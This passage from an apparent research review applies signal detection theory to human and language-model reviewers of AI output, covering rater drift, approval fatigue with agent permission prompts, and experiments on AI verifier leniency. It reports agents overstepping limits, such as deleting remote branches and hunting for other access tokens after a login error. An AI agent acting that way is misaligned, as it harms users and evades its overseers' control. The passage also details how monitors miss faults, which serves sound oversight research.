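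The blood tests also gave some information about discrimination. Six doctors' impairment ratings had little or no correlation with blood alcohol. A perfect correlation would be unrealistic because some people tolerate alcohol well, but these six seem to have been worse than their colleagues at telling degrees of drunkenness apart.

These differences are between people, and Kuepper and Hartung did not examine whether anyone changed over time. They still matter for measuring drift, because a team's average threshold can change when people join or leave, even if each person's threshold stays the same. This is a particular risk in AI labelling, where companies often hire new raters for each project.

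### New raters for new models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether new versions of AI models were safer than old ones. They gave the same 726 prompts, designed to elicit harmful answers, to four models and later to their successors. Seventeen people rated the first set of answers on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", and 12 people rated the second, for a total of 82,256 ratings. Ford and colleagues concluded that the GPT and Claude models had become more vulnerable to these prompts, and the Pixtral and Qwen models somewhat less so.

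Stricter raters would also make a new model look more harmful. The ratings themselves give some reason for concern, because the result for GPT depends on where one draws the line:

| | Mildly harmful or worse | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 19.2%, then 26.6% | 9.4%, then 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | 10.7%, then 19.2% | 3.2%, then 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B, then Large | 62.4%, then 54.9% | 37.6%, then 29.2% |
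| Qwen VL Plus, then Omni | 38.6%, then 33.9% | 20.5%, then 18.2% |

GPT got worse by the first standard and better by the second. The first standard depends on the line between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", where raters disagreed most often. If the second group drew that line slightly lower, that difference would account for some of the increase.

A rater's strictness would also affect some models' results more than others. Flat refusals made up 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o and only 0.4% of those for GPT-5. Even a very strict rater will seldom call "I can't help with that" harmful, but may object to a full answer to a dubious request.

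Ford and colleagues accounted for differences between raters by giving each one a level of severity in their statistical model, much as in the multilevel models described earlier. The model includes 29 people, the sum of the 17 in one phase and the 12 in the other, so it seems that nobody rated answers in both. It therefore can't compare how any one person rated an old AI model and its successor. Instead, it treats both groups as random samples from the same population of raters.

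On that assumption, the difference between the average severity of two random groups of raters would have a standard error of 0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12), or 0.23, where 0.60 is the standard deviation of individual raters' severity in log odds. Ford and colleagues report almost the same standard error, 0.23 or 0.24, for comparisons between models across phases, but only about 0.06 for comparisons between two models in the first phase. Nearly all of the uncertainty about whether a new model is more harmful than an old one therefore comes from having changed the raters.

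A chance difference between the groups could plausibly shift every comparison by about 0.45 in either direction. For prompts with images, all four models changed by more than that. GPT rose by 1.4 and Claude by 1.2, while Pixtral fell by 0.8 and Qwen by 0.7. For text-only prompts, only GPT changed by more than 0.45, and it became less harmful.

The model does not account for anything that affected the second group as a whole, such as different training or a widely reported AI incident between the two phases. Ford and colleagues measured how well raters agreed within each phase, but agreement can't reveal a shift that the whole group shares.

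The models' ratings moved in opposite directions, which is this study's best protection against a difference in strictness between the two groups of raters. If the second group was stricter by a constant amount, the ratings of all four new models would have risen, but that can't explain why GPT became worse by about 2.2 relative to Pixtral on prompts with images. The relative changes are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute ones. Having the second group also rate some of the old answers would have tested for a difference in strictness directly.

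### Hidden repeats

Reviewers' standards can change during a project even when the reviewers stay the same. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of prose style. Two annotators read 1,000 research-paper sentences containing "rather than" and marked each use as annoying or legitimate. They worked in two batches on different days and did not know which paper a sentence came from. In each batch, the researchers repeated 40 sentences that an annotator had seen early on, without identifying them as repeats.

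The first annotator gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats, and the second on 67 of 80. On the second reading, the first annotator labeled three more sentences as annoying and removed that label from four, while the second added it to two and removed it from none. These changes show little sign of drift.

The overall rates suggest otherwise, because the second annotator found 5.6% of sentences from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. That difference is near the limit of what chance would produce. The repeats were poorly suited to detecting the change because they compared labels within each batch, and the change seems to have come between batches. There were also too few repeats, since a rise of 4.4 percentage points would add only three or four "annoying" labels among 80. When the cases of interest are rare, hidden repeats need to be numerous or include many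 cases near the threshold.

The first annotator's rate for 2026 papers was about 11.5% in both batches. In a separate set of sentences that the annotators labelled later, it was 17.9%, while the second annotator's rate was only 5.0%. The first annotator had reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, which fits the increase. The sentences came from different papers, which may explain some of these changes. But if both annotators drifted, they did so in opposite directions, and averaging their rates would have hidden much of the drift.

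Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some sentences from 2019 papers in the second batch. Those sentences are rarely annoying, and including them was meant to guard against the effect that led people to call purple dots blue.

This study can't separate the annotator's threshold from discrimination, because there is no correct answer beyond whether a sentence annoys the annotator. Harm ratings are partly subjective in the same way. Hidden repeats can show that a safety reviewer's judgments have changed, but not whether they have improved unless the correct answers are known.

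### Growing used to an agent's requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests from AI agents. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful about the requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. The researchers suspect that the first figure is too low, because people may not notice or admit their own carelessness. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through social media and professional contacts, so the figures may not represent programmers in general.

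One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept requesting similar ones. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and read nothing the agent produced, only testing it afterwards. A third said that checking every request defeated the purpose of using an agent, because there was something to click every ten seconds.

These accounts fit both of the earlier explanations for why people blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so they don't show whether discrimination or the threshold changed. Some interviewees clicked through requests without looking closely, and 31.8% of those surveyed said they paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable. But 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is reasonable because a mistake does less damage there.

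Salerno and colleagues warn companies not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. Some permission systems use a person's past decisions to predict future ones. If the person made those decisions while tired or facing a deadline, the system would learn their worst habits and apply them automatically.

One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. This is the closest evidence in these records on the effect of reading an incident report, but it is one person's recollection. The same person had also seen an agent ask to delete the C drive, so reading may not have been the only cause. The account also doesn't show whether this person became better at recognising dangerous requests or just refused more requests overall.

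## Experiments with language models as reviewers

A language model normally starts each conversation afresh, so researchers can show it the same case many times, change only the text that comes before, and attribute any consistent change in its verdicts to that text. The software practitioner who became more cautious after reading "horror stories", by contrast, can't forget the stories and judge the same requests again. Researchers can also collect thousands of a model's verdicts on cases with known answers, which is rarely practical with people.

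Companies already use models to review other models' work, so these experiments matter even though they are only indirect evidence about people. None of them used an incident report, and the closest material to one was a completed check of an earlier case.

### An earlier audit and repair

In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three models to check step-by-step solutions to math problems. Human annotators had already identified the solutions that contained errors. The main comparisons used 465 correct solutions to measure the false-alarm rate and 929 incorrect ones to measure the hit rate. The models judged each solution eight times, with some randomness in their output, because a single verdict might not reveal a small change in the tendency to flag errors.

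In the main condition, the conversation began with a finished exchange about a different problem, in which the model had audited a solution and then corrected it when asked. The next request presented the solution to be judged and was character-for-character identical across all conditions.

In the control condition, the researchers began by asking the model to restate a problem in its own words without solving it. This exchange was about as long as the audit and repair it replaced. The control was needed because any earlier text can have an effect, and the restatement alone raised one model's false-alarm rate by 1.6 percentage points. The researchers also repeated everything with five wordings of the audit request, since trivial differences in phrasing can change a model's answers.

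Compared with the restatement, the audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. To see whether the models had become more discriminating or more lenient, Mazaheri and Mazaheri compared d' and c with and without the earlier exchange. The table shows the rates for their main wording, with d' and c calculated from them:

| Model | Earlier exchange | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
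|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 0.908 | 0.185 | 2.23 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Audit and repair | 0.905 | 0.157 | 2.32 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 0.901 | 0.232 | 2.02 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Audit and repair | 0.885 | 0.197 | 2.05 | −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | None | 0.969 | 0.691 | 1.37 | −1.18 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Audit and repair | 0.957 | 0.626 | 1.40 | −1.02 |

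The threshold became more lenient in all 15 combinations, and in 13 of them the change remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The change in d' was not significant in any combination.

This is good evidence of a change in threshold, but weaker evidence that discrimination stayed the same, because the standard error of d' is twice that of c. Estimated d' also rose in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the typical combination, c changed 1.85 times as much as d', so a small improvement in discrimination is quite possible. For Qwen3.6-27B at the main wording, d' rose by more than c did.

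A follow-up is more convincing on this point. The researchers let the two Qwen models reason at length before answering, which cut their false-alarm rates to about 6% even without an earlier exchange. The audit and repair still lowered false alarms by nearly a fifth compared with the restatement. Compared with no earlier exchange, they raised c by 0.09 in one model and 0.06 in the other, and changed d' by less than 0.01 in both. The 95% intervals for d' extend no further than about −0.08 to 0.09, which rules out all but small changes. This test covered only two models and one wording.

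### When the earlier audit found an error

Incident reports describe failures, so the most relevant version of the experiment is the one in which the earlier solution really was wrong. In that version, Ministral became more lenient after finding the error, though one might expect it to become more suspicious. Its false-alarm rate was four to six points lower than after an ordinary audit and repair, a significant difference for all five wordings.

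The other two models did not clearly show this. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a significant difference with only one wording. Qwen3.6-27B had none, but the test hardly worked on it, because 37 of its 50 supposed repairs still ended with a verdict that the solution was correct.

Ministral's ordinary audits provide some further support. Ministral had wrongly reported an error in 33 of 50 correct solutions. Its false-alarm rate fell by 10.3 points after those audits but hardly changed after the others. Neither comparison isolates the effect of finding an error, since the earlier solutions may also have differed in content and difficulty.

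The choice of models also limits the main result. Before testing their hypothesis, Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked whether five models responded to instructions to be strict or lenient, and dropped the two that didn't. After an audit and repair, one of these, Gemma-4-31B, moved in the opposite direction, with its false-alarm rate rising by 1.6 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.8). The result of 15 out of 15 therefore describes three models that respond to how a task is framed, and the 15 combinations are not independent confirmations.

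Even among the three, explicit instructions did not always have a larger effect than history. The researchers told Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that errors were very rare and that reviewers faced more criticism for false alarms than for misses. This lowered its false-alarm rate by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. The audit and repair, which contained no such advice, lowered it by 3.6 points compared with the restatement.

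### Why leniency helped

The models started out too strict for this task, at least if misses and false alarms are equally bad. Ministral flagged 69% of the correct solutions. One researcher examined 50 of these false alarms and judged 41 simply wrong. Another eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and in one case the annotators had probably missed a real error. In one of those 41, Ministral described a multiplication as correct but flagged the solution for how it handled the units.

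Becoming more lenient therefore mostly removed mistakes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of correct solutions passed, rose in all 15 combinations and significantly in six. Mazaheri and Mazaheri conclude that these models were right to become more lenient on these problems, but warn against relying on leniency elsewhere.

That warning is justified, because balanced accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight. If half of the solutions are wrong, the figures in the table imply that Ministral avoided about five false alarms for each extra miss, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B only about two. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm would consider both changes harmful. If only 5% of solutions are wrong, Ministral avoids about 100 false alarms per extra miss, and the same person should welcome Ministral's change. When the Qwen models reasoned first,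 they already raised few false alarms, and greater leniency did not improve their balanced accuracy.

### Histories of rejection

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, seems to have found the opposite effect. Twelve models answered questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, where "no" amounts to a flag. Before each test item, the models saw 5 to 50 earlier judgements, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit concludes from 84,088 responses that mostly negative histories made judgements more negative, and had a stronger effect than mostly positive ones. Mazaheri and Mazaheri say their own result contradicts this.

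The numbers in *AMEL* do not support that reading. For a mostly negative history, Temkit's formula subtracts the share of "no" answers without the history from the share with it. The average was −0.113, so the models said "no" about 11 percentage points less often. For a mostly positive history, the formula uses "yes" answers, which became five points more common. By this arithmetic, both kinds of history made the models more lenient, and negative histories had the larger effect.

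Temkit's examples are consistent with the arithmetic but not with the conclusion that a history of rejections makes a model stricter. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time when it saw them alone, but approved them every time after ten mostly negative judgements. When Temkit measured the probabilities of the model's answers about code, "yes" also became more likely after either kind of history. Unless the formula or the examples contain a mistake, Temkit's data agree with the result from Ministral. Either way, the data are poor evidence for Temkit's conclusion.

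The other items in a prompt can also change individual verdicts without an obvious overall effect. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studied the common practice of putting many items into one prompt to save money. Five small models judged 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Moving items to different batches changed 11–22% of decisions about whether comments were harmful or students' answers were correct. Yet the area under the ROC curve differed by only −0.033 to 0.010 from its value when the models judged each item alone.

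These results are compatible because a small difference in evidence can change the decision on any case near the threshold. Suppose an item's scores in two batches are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and the threshold is at the median. Then the two decisions differ for arccos(0.9)/π, or about 14%, of items. Even with a correlation of 0.99, they differ for 4.5%.

Xie and Alanwar also altered the batches while a model was working through them. Replacing the model's own earlier verdicts changed 7–23% of its later decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. A model reviewer's threshold may therefore depend on both the cases it has read and its verdicts on them.

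### Accounts of checking, and hit rates near 100%

Chen and colleagues varied what accompanied the current case rather than an earlier one. In 19 tasks, an AI assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or failed one, such as the budget. Five models read the recommendation and customer reviews, then decided whether to accept the recommendation. When the restaurant failed a requirement, one of the reviews always revealed it.

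Some recommendations came alone, and others came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. In the most elaborate account, the assistant claimed to have re-examined the exact requirement a bad recommendation violated. Such claims made some models much stricter, rather than reassuring them as one might fear. The false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% for qwen3-next-80b, from 53% to 75% for minimax-m2.5 and from 37% to 58% for gemma-3-27b. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

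Part of the problem was that the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, so the models could not verify the assistant's claims. With the most elaborate account, adding the names cut qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%, which was still far higher than the 25% without an account.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts moved the threshold and left discrimination intact. For all five models together, d' was 2.42 without an account and 2.68 with the most elaborate one. But the models missed only about four of 285 bad recommendations without an account and none with the most elaborate one. The d' of 2.68 therefore depends on the correction for extreme rates, and would be about 0.65 higher if the models had made ten times as many decisions and still missed nothing.

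Combining the models also conceals large differences. The published false-alarm rates and thresholds make it possible to work out the rest for two of them:

| Model | Account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | None | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2.19 | −1.29 |
| qwen3-next-80b | Most elaborate | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | −2.05 |
| gemma-3-27b | None | 0.95 | 0.37 | 1.88 | −0.61 |
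| gemma-3-27b | Most elaborate | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2.19 | −1.29 |

Discrimination seems to collapse in Qwen3-next-80b and improve in Gemma-3-27b, but neither change is trustworthy. Gemma's improvement comes partly from the disappearance of three misses. Qwen's decline could be a ceiling effect, because its hit rate had no room to rise when it became stricter. To keep a d' of 2.19 while flagging 96% of good recommendations, Qwen would have to miss only about one bad recommendation in 20,000. It made 57 decisions about bad recommendations in each condition. Catching all 57 is compatible with that miss rate, but also with a true hit rate of 95%, at which it could no longer tell good recommendations from bad ones.

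The models' reasons are better evidence than d' here. In 98% of hits, the model correctly named the requirement that the restaurant failed, and this share hardly varied between accounts. The accounts evidently didn't stop models from recognising a fault they could see. The accounts may still have made good recommendations look worse, but c would shift in the same way if they had only lowered the models' tolerance for doubt. Including errors that the models sometimes missed would have allowed a proper test of discrimination.

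The practical advice depends on the same four misses. Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed account is worth including only if a miss is at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. One or two more misses in either condition would change that figure considerably.

### Longer sequences and the index H − F

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, studied how many of an AI agent's planned actions a model should review at once. Each faulty sequence ended with one wrong action, such as cancelling another customer's order. A matching sequence was identical except that it ended with the right action. Six models reviewed sequences of one to eight actions. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B in a simulated shop, with d' and c calculated from the published rates:

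| Actions reviewed | Hit rate (H) | False-alarm rate (F) | H − F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.419 | 0.35 | 0.93 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.795 | 0.194 | 0.60 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.895 | 0.548 | 0.35 | 1.13 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.806 | 0.11 | 0.51 | −1.12 |
| 8 | 0.970 | 0.935 | 0.04 | 0.37 | −1.70 |

When the sequences had eight actions, the model caught 97% of the faulty ones but also flagged 29 of the 31 correct ones. The hit rate alone would make the model seem better at reviewing longer sequences.

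Han and colleagues measure discrimination by H − F, also known as informedness or Youden's index. It is 0 for a reviewer who flags everything, flags nothing or guesses, and 1 for a perfect reviewer. It doesn't depend on the base rate. But it does depend on the threshold, which is easiest to see by writing both rates in terms of d' and c:

H − F = Φ(d'/2 − c) − Φ(−d'/2 − c)

H − F is the vertical distance on an ROC graph from the reviewer's point to the diagonal that represents guessing. Under the equal-variance model, this distance is greatest when c is 0 and shrinks as the reviewer becomes stricter or more lenient, even though the curve stays the same.

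When Llama-3.3-70B reviewed two actions, its threshold was almost ideal for maximizing H − F, so any large shift in threshold would have lowered its score. If c had moved to −1.70 and d' had stayed at 1.69, H − F would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.19. If d' had fallen to 0.37 and c had stayed at 0.02, H − F would have fallen to 0.15. Either change can therefore produce a low H − F, and the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The estimates suggest that both c and d' changed, though d' is imprecise because there were few correct sequences.

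Han and colleagues checked for this problem by also asking models for the probability, from 0 to 100, that a sequence was faulty. In the simulated shop, the area under the ROC curve fell for every model as sequences grew from two actions to eight, so discrimination had declined. Han and colleagues found no such fall for five of the six models in a second setting, where agents worked across several apps. In that setting, the drop in H − F between two and eight actions may reflect a change in threshold.

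Much of this effect came from missing information rather than overload. When a model reviewed eight actions at once, it lacked the results of the first seven because the agent had not yet carried them out. Supplying those results cut Llama-3.3-70B's false-alarm rate for eight actions in the shop from 93.5% to 29.0% and raised H − F from 0.04 to 0.49.

### Instructions and stated base rates

The earlier discussion of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* left open whether the effect on the threshold (c) was larger than the effect on sensitivity (d') or only easier to detect. The averages suggest it was larger. Across 13 models, c was 0.30 when system prompts emphasised refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 when they emphasised answering, and every model moved in that direction. Doubling this difference of 0.25 to put it on a scale comparable with d' gives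 0.50, while the largest reported difference in d' between two kinds of prompt was 0.21. These models were deciding whether to refuse requests, which is not quite the same as reviewing another system's work.

Telling a model how common a category is can greatly shift its judgements. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models' judgements of texts with those of an ideal observer. If the stated share of one category rises from 20% to 80%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so the ideal observer's log odds should rise by ln(16), or 2.77. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, models shifted by only 6–51% of this amount. After post-training, five of six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times this amount. Attempts to change only the threshold also changed sensitivity (d') by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction.

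### Unequal spreads in models

Models can also violate the assumption that evidence has the same spread for both kinds of case. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models factual questions and used the probability each model assigned to its own answer as evidence that the answer was correct. The slope of the ROC curve, plotted as z(H) against z(F), was below 1 in all 42 conditions, mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. A typical value for human recognition memory is about 0.8.

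Cacioli treats a correct answer as the signal, so these slopes mean that evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. A reviewer's signal is a wrong answer, which inverts the slopes from 0.52 to 0.84 to about 1.2 to 1.9. With a slope above 1, leniency alone would lower a reviewing model's d'.

The models that audited mathematical solutions show the opposite tendency, with d' usually rising slightly as they became more lenient. For Ministral and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at the main wording, a change in threshold alone would explain the rise if their slopes were about 0.8 and 0.7. Qwen3.6-27B would need an implausible slope of 0.2, so chance or a real improvement in sensitivity is more likely. All three models gave a confidence rating with each verdict, so it should be possible to estimate the slopes and use d_a instead of d'.

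### What carries over to people

Measurement problems, such as hit rates near 100% and the dependence of H − F on the threshold, apply to any reviewer because they come from arithmetic.

An earlier case could plausibly move a person's threshold too, even if the present case stays the same. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that people rate items relative to others they have seen and avoid long runs of the same decision. But neither Temkit nor Chen and colleagues tested people on the same items, so there is no direct comparison with human reviewers.

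The direction of the effect in models is a poor guide to what people would do. An audit and repair made three models more lenient and a fourth stricter, while accounts of claimed checking made several models stricter. In the earlier exchange in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, the model also repaired the real errors it found, whereas an incident report often describes an error that somebody missed. A person might relax after seeing an error repaired and become more suspicious after reading about one that was missed.

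We also can't assume that the effects would be the same size. People in the dots experiment underreacted to a stated likelihood, while most of the post-trained models overreacted to a stated base rate. Models also have nothing personal at stake, unlike the Taiwanese doctors who had to sign their decisions. Thousands of verdicts from three models show precisely how those three reviewers behave but very little about how reviewers in general vary, so they don't make up for these differences.

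Earlier material also affects models and people over different timescales. An earlier exchange stays in a model's context word for word until the conversation ends, and normally has no effect after that. A person may forget the details of an incident report within days but remain uneasy for weeks. A model with fixed weights has no equivalent of that slow change, although the threshold can shift abruptly if the developer replaces the model. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* reports that the choice of model explained far more of the variation in thresholds than the instructions did.

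## Designing a test of drift after incident reports

Unlike a language model, a person can't judge the same case afresh after reading an incident report, so a study of human reviewers has to compare groups who read different texts. The design proposed below combines methods already described, and nobody appears to have run it.

### Reports and test cases

Suppose reviewers approve or block commands that an AI agent proposes to run. The test would include two types of unsafe command, and Anthropic's internal incident log has examples of both. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the remote server. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

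The test would pair each unsafe command with the same command in a situation that makes it acceptable, for instance one where the user had listed the branches to delete. Without these pairs, a reviewer who began to block every deletion might seem to have learned to recognise the dangerous ones.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) could supply such pairs, since it recreates real incidents, including a deletion during a code freeze, alongside harmless controls. But researchers couldn't count on an agent to repeat the dangerous action. When two commercial coding agents were run through ten destructive incidents for the paper, neither did any harm in nine of them. It would be simpler to write the dangerous command into the permission prompt, as Anthropic did when it tested people on these prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so nothing dangerous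 ran when they approved the command.

The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to read one of four kinds of text:

| Group | Example of a text |
|---|---|
| Missed harm, matched type | A reviewer approved a deletion that erased a colleague's work |
| Missed harm, different type | A reviewer let an agent post a confidential script on a public site |
| Over-blocking | A reviewer blocked a legitimate clean-up, the disk filled and a service failed |
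| Neutral | A description of how the agent handles routine work |

In the matched group, half of the reviewers would read about deletions and half about access tokens, so each type of command would be the matched type for some reviewers and the unmatched type for others. All the texts would be the same length. Each group would need several texts, because a single report might have an unusual effect for reasons unrelated to its type.

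### Before, after and later

Each reviewer would judge 80 commands before reading the incident reports and 80 afterwards, with 40 unsafe commands each time. The researchers would prepare three equivalent sets of commands, decide the correct answers in advance, and rotate the sets between the first test, the second test and a follow-up. Reviewers would get no feedback, because feedback alone could shift their thresholds.

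Using half unsafe commands makes the study affordable, but it is unlike real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how much this can matter. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later judged the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer. The table adds d' and c to the published error rates:

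| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 0.88 | 0.27 | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The radiologists were stricter in the laboratory. They may also have discriminated better there, but with only 50 cases of each kind in the clinic, the difference in d' could easily be due to chance. The setting changed along with the share of cancers, so either could have moved the threshold.

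Reviewers would probably be stricter in a study with many unsafe commands than they are at work, so an incident report might increase their strictness less than it would at work. A smaller group of reviewers could therefore do a version in which 10% of commands are unsafe. This version would take each person longer, because they would have to judge 400 commands to see 40 unsafe ones.

Reviewers would first decide whether to block a command and then rate their confidence. Deciding first keeps the task close to the real one, and the ratings let researchers estimate the slope needed for d_a. Sterchi and colleagues used ratings in a second experiment, with 124 airport security officers, and estimated a slope of 0.5, far from the slope of 1 that d' assumes. The method assumes that people base their confidence on the same evidence as their decision. Blocking a command should also take some effort,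 such as writing a short explanation, or reviewers might become stricter than they would at work.

The suspicion that players of *Bad News* acquired lasted longer when they took repeated tests. The researchers could therefore retest a random half of the reviewers after two weeks and the other half after nine, so that nobody in the nine-week group has taken an extra test in between.

### Reading the results

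Everyone's threshold may change between the two tests through practice or boredom, so the changes that matter are those relative to the neutral group:

| Text | Change in c | Change in d' | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm, matched or different type | Falls for all commands | None | General suspicion |
| Missed harm, matched type | Falls for the matched type only | None | Suspicion of such commands, whether safe or unsafe |
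| Missed harm, matched type | Falls somewhat for the matched type, with no more false alarms | Rises for the matched type only | Reviewers learned a warning sign |
| Missed harm, either type | Little | Rises for all commands | Reviewers examined commands more carefully |
| Missed harm, either type | Rises | None | Milder cases now seem acceptable, or the report was reassuring |
| Over-blocking | Rises | None | Reviewers try to avoid the error they read about |
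| Over-blocking | Falls | None | Any account of a failure causes alarm |
| Any | Any | Falls | Distraction, or a change in threshold that only looks like worse discrimination |

A rise in d' for the matched type alone would be the best evidence that reviewers learned something from a report. If d' rose equally for both types, reviewers might simply have spent longer on each command, so the study should record decision times.

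In the third row, c falls only because the halfway point moves, so the researchers should also report −z(F), the threshold's distance from the average safe command. Before concluding that an incident report worsened discrimination, they should check that d_a fell as well and that thresholds haven't just become more varied.

If neither measure changes, the researchers should claim that a report had no effect only if the intervals exclude changes large enough to matter.

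### How many reviewers

Suppose that each group makes 200 judgments of safe commands and 200 of unsafe ones after reading, with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. If all the judgments are independent, the variances are:

Var[z(H)] = 0.21/(200 × 0.348²) = 0.0087

Var[z(F)] = 0.16/(200 × 0.280²) = 0.0102

These add up to 0.0189, the variance of d' in one group, and the variance of c is a quarter of that. Comparing two groups doubles both variances, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.19 for d' and 0.10 for c. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.54 for d' and 0.27 for c.

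This study would almost certainly detect the stricter reviewer's threshold shift in the main example, where c fell by 0.52. It would have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the other version, where d' rose by 0.51.

However, the judgments aren't independent, because some reviewers are stricter than others. If 20 reviewers in each group provide the 200 judgments of each kind, and their thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of the group's average c increases by 0.5²/20 = 0.0125. The smallest shift the study could reliably detect would nearly double, from 0.27 to 0.52.

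Testing people before and after they read removes the stable differences between them, but people will still change by different amounts. The table assumes that these individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 for c and 0.2 for d'. In its second row, where nobody takes an earlier test, d' varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.3. The last two rows also allow for differences between texts, on the assumption that the effects of texts of the same kind have a standard deviation of 0.15 on each measure:

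| Design, per group | Detectable difference in c | Detectable difference in d' |
|---|---|---|
| 200 safe and 200 unsafe judgments, all independent | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| The same number from 20 reviewers, tested only after reading | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 50 reviewers, each judging 40 safe and 40 unsafe commands before and after | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| As above, with 4 different texts | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| As above, with 12 different texts | 0.27 | 0.32 |

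With only four texts per group, recruiting more reviewers would help very little. Even with unlimited reviewers, the test could not reliably detect a shift in c smaller than about 0.3, because the four reports chosen might be unusually alarming. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had a milder version of this problem because they reused 50 earlier exchanges across 465 problems. Allowing for this reuse widened the intervals for their main result by a median of 14%.

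Detecting an improvement confined to the matched type is harder still. The researchers would have to compare the change in d' for matched commands with the change for unmatched ones, and then compare that difference with the same difference in the neutral group. Each change would be estimated from only half of the commands. With 50 reviewers per group, d' would have to rise by about 0.49 more for the matched type than for the unmatched type, even if we ignore differences between people and between texts. Detecting a gap of 0.3 would require about 130 reviewers per group.

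A reasonable version might have 130 reviewers in each of the matched and neutral groups and 50 in each of the other two, with 12 texts per group. Each of the 360 reviewers would make 160 decisions before the follow-up, which would take just under an hour at 20 seconds per decision. The researchers should name one main comparison before collecting data, because testing three groups against the neutral one with a simple correction for multiple tests raises the smallest detectable difference by about 15%.

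These figures are rough and depend on guesses about how much people and texts vary. A pilot study could improve those guesses. Samara recommends simulating the planned study many times and fitting the intended model to each simulated dataset. In the tutorial's example, 40 people making ten judgments each give a standard error below 0.15, but that is for the regression's intercept. Samara advises simulating c directly if the study is about c.

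### Seeded cases in ordinary work

An organisation also needs to know whether its own reviewers are drifting, and ordinary work supplies very few unsafe cases for measuring that. To test its automatic reviewer, Anthropic used 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code but only 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says the second set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. The 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangers that nobody noticed, which would reveal the most about a reviewer's misses.

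Airports solve the shortage by creating test cases. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the officer reports something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether it had added an item. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 officers at one European airport saw in 2.9% of bags over four years.

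In 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, officers' odds of passing were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their hit rate on projected items. This is good evidence that seeded cases measure something relevant. But officers caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected items, so a hit rate on seeded cases may overstate the hit rate on real dangers.

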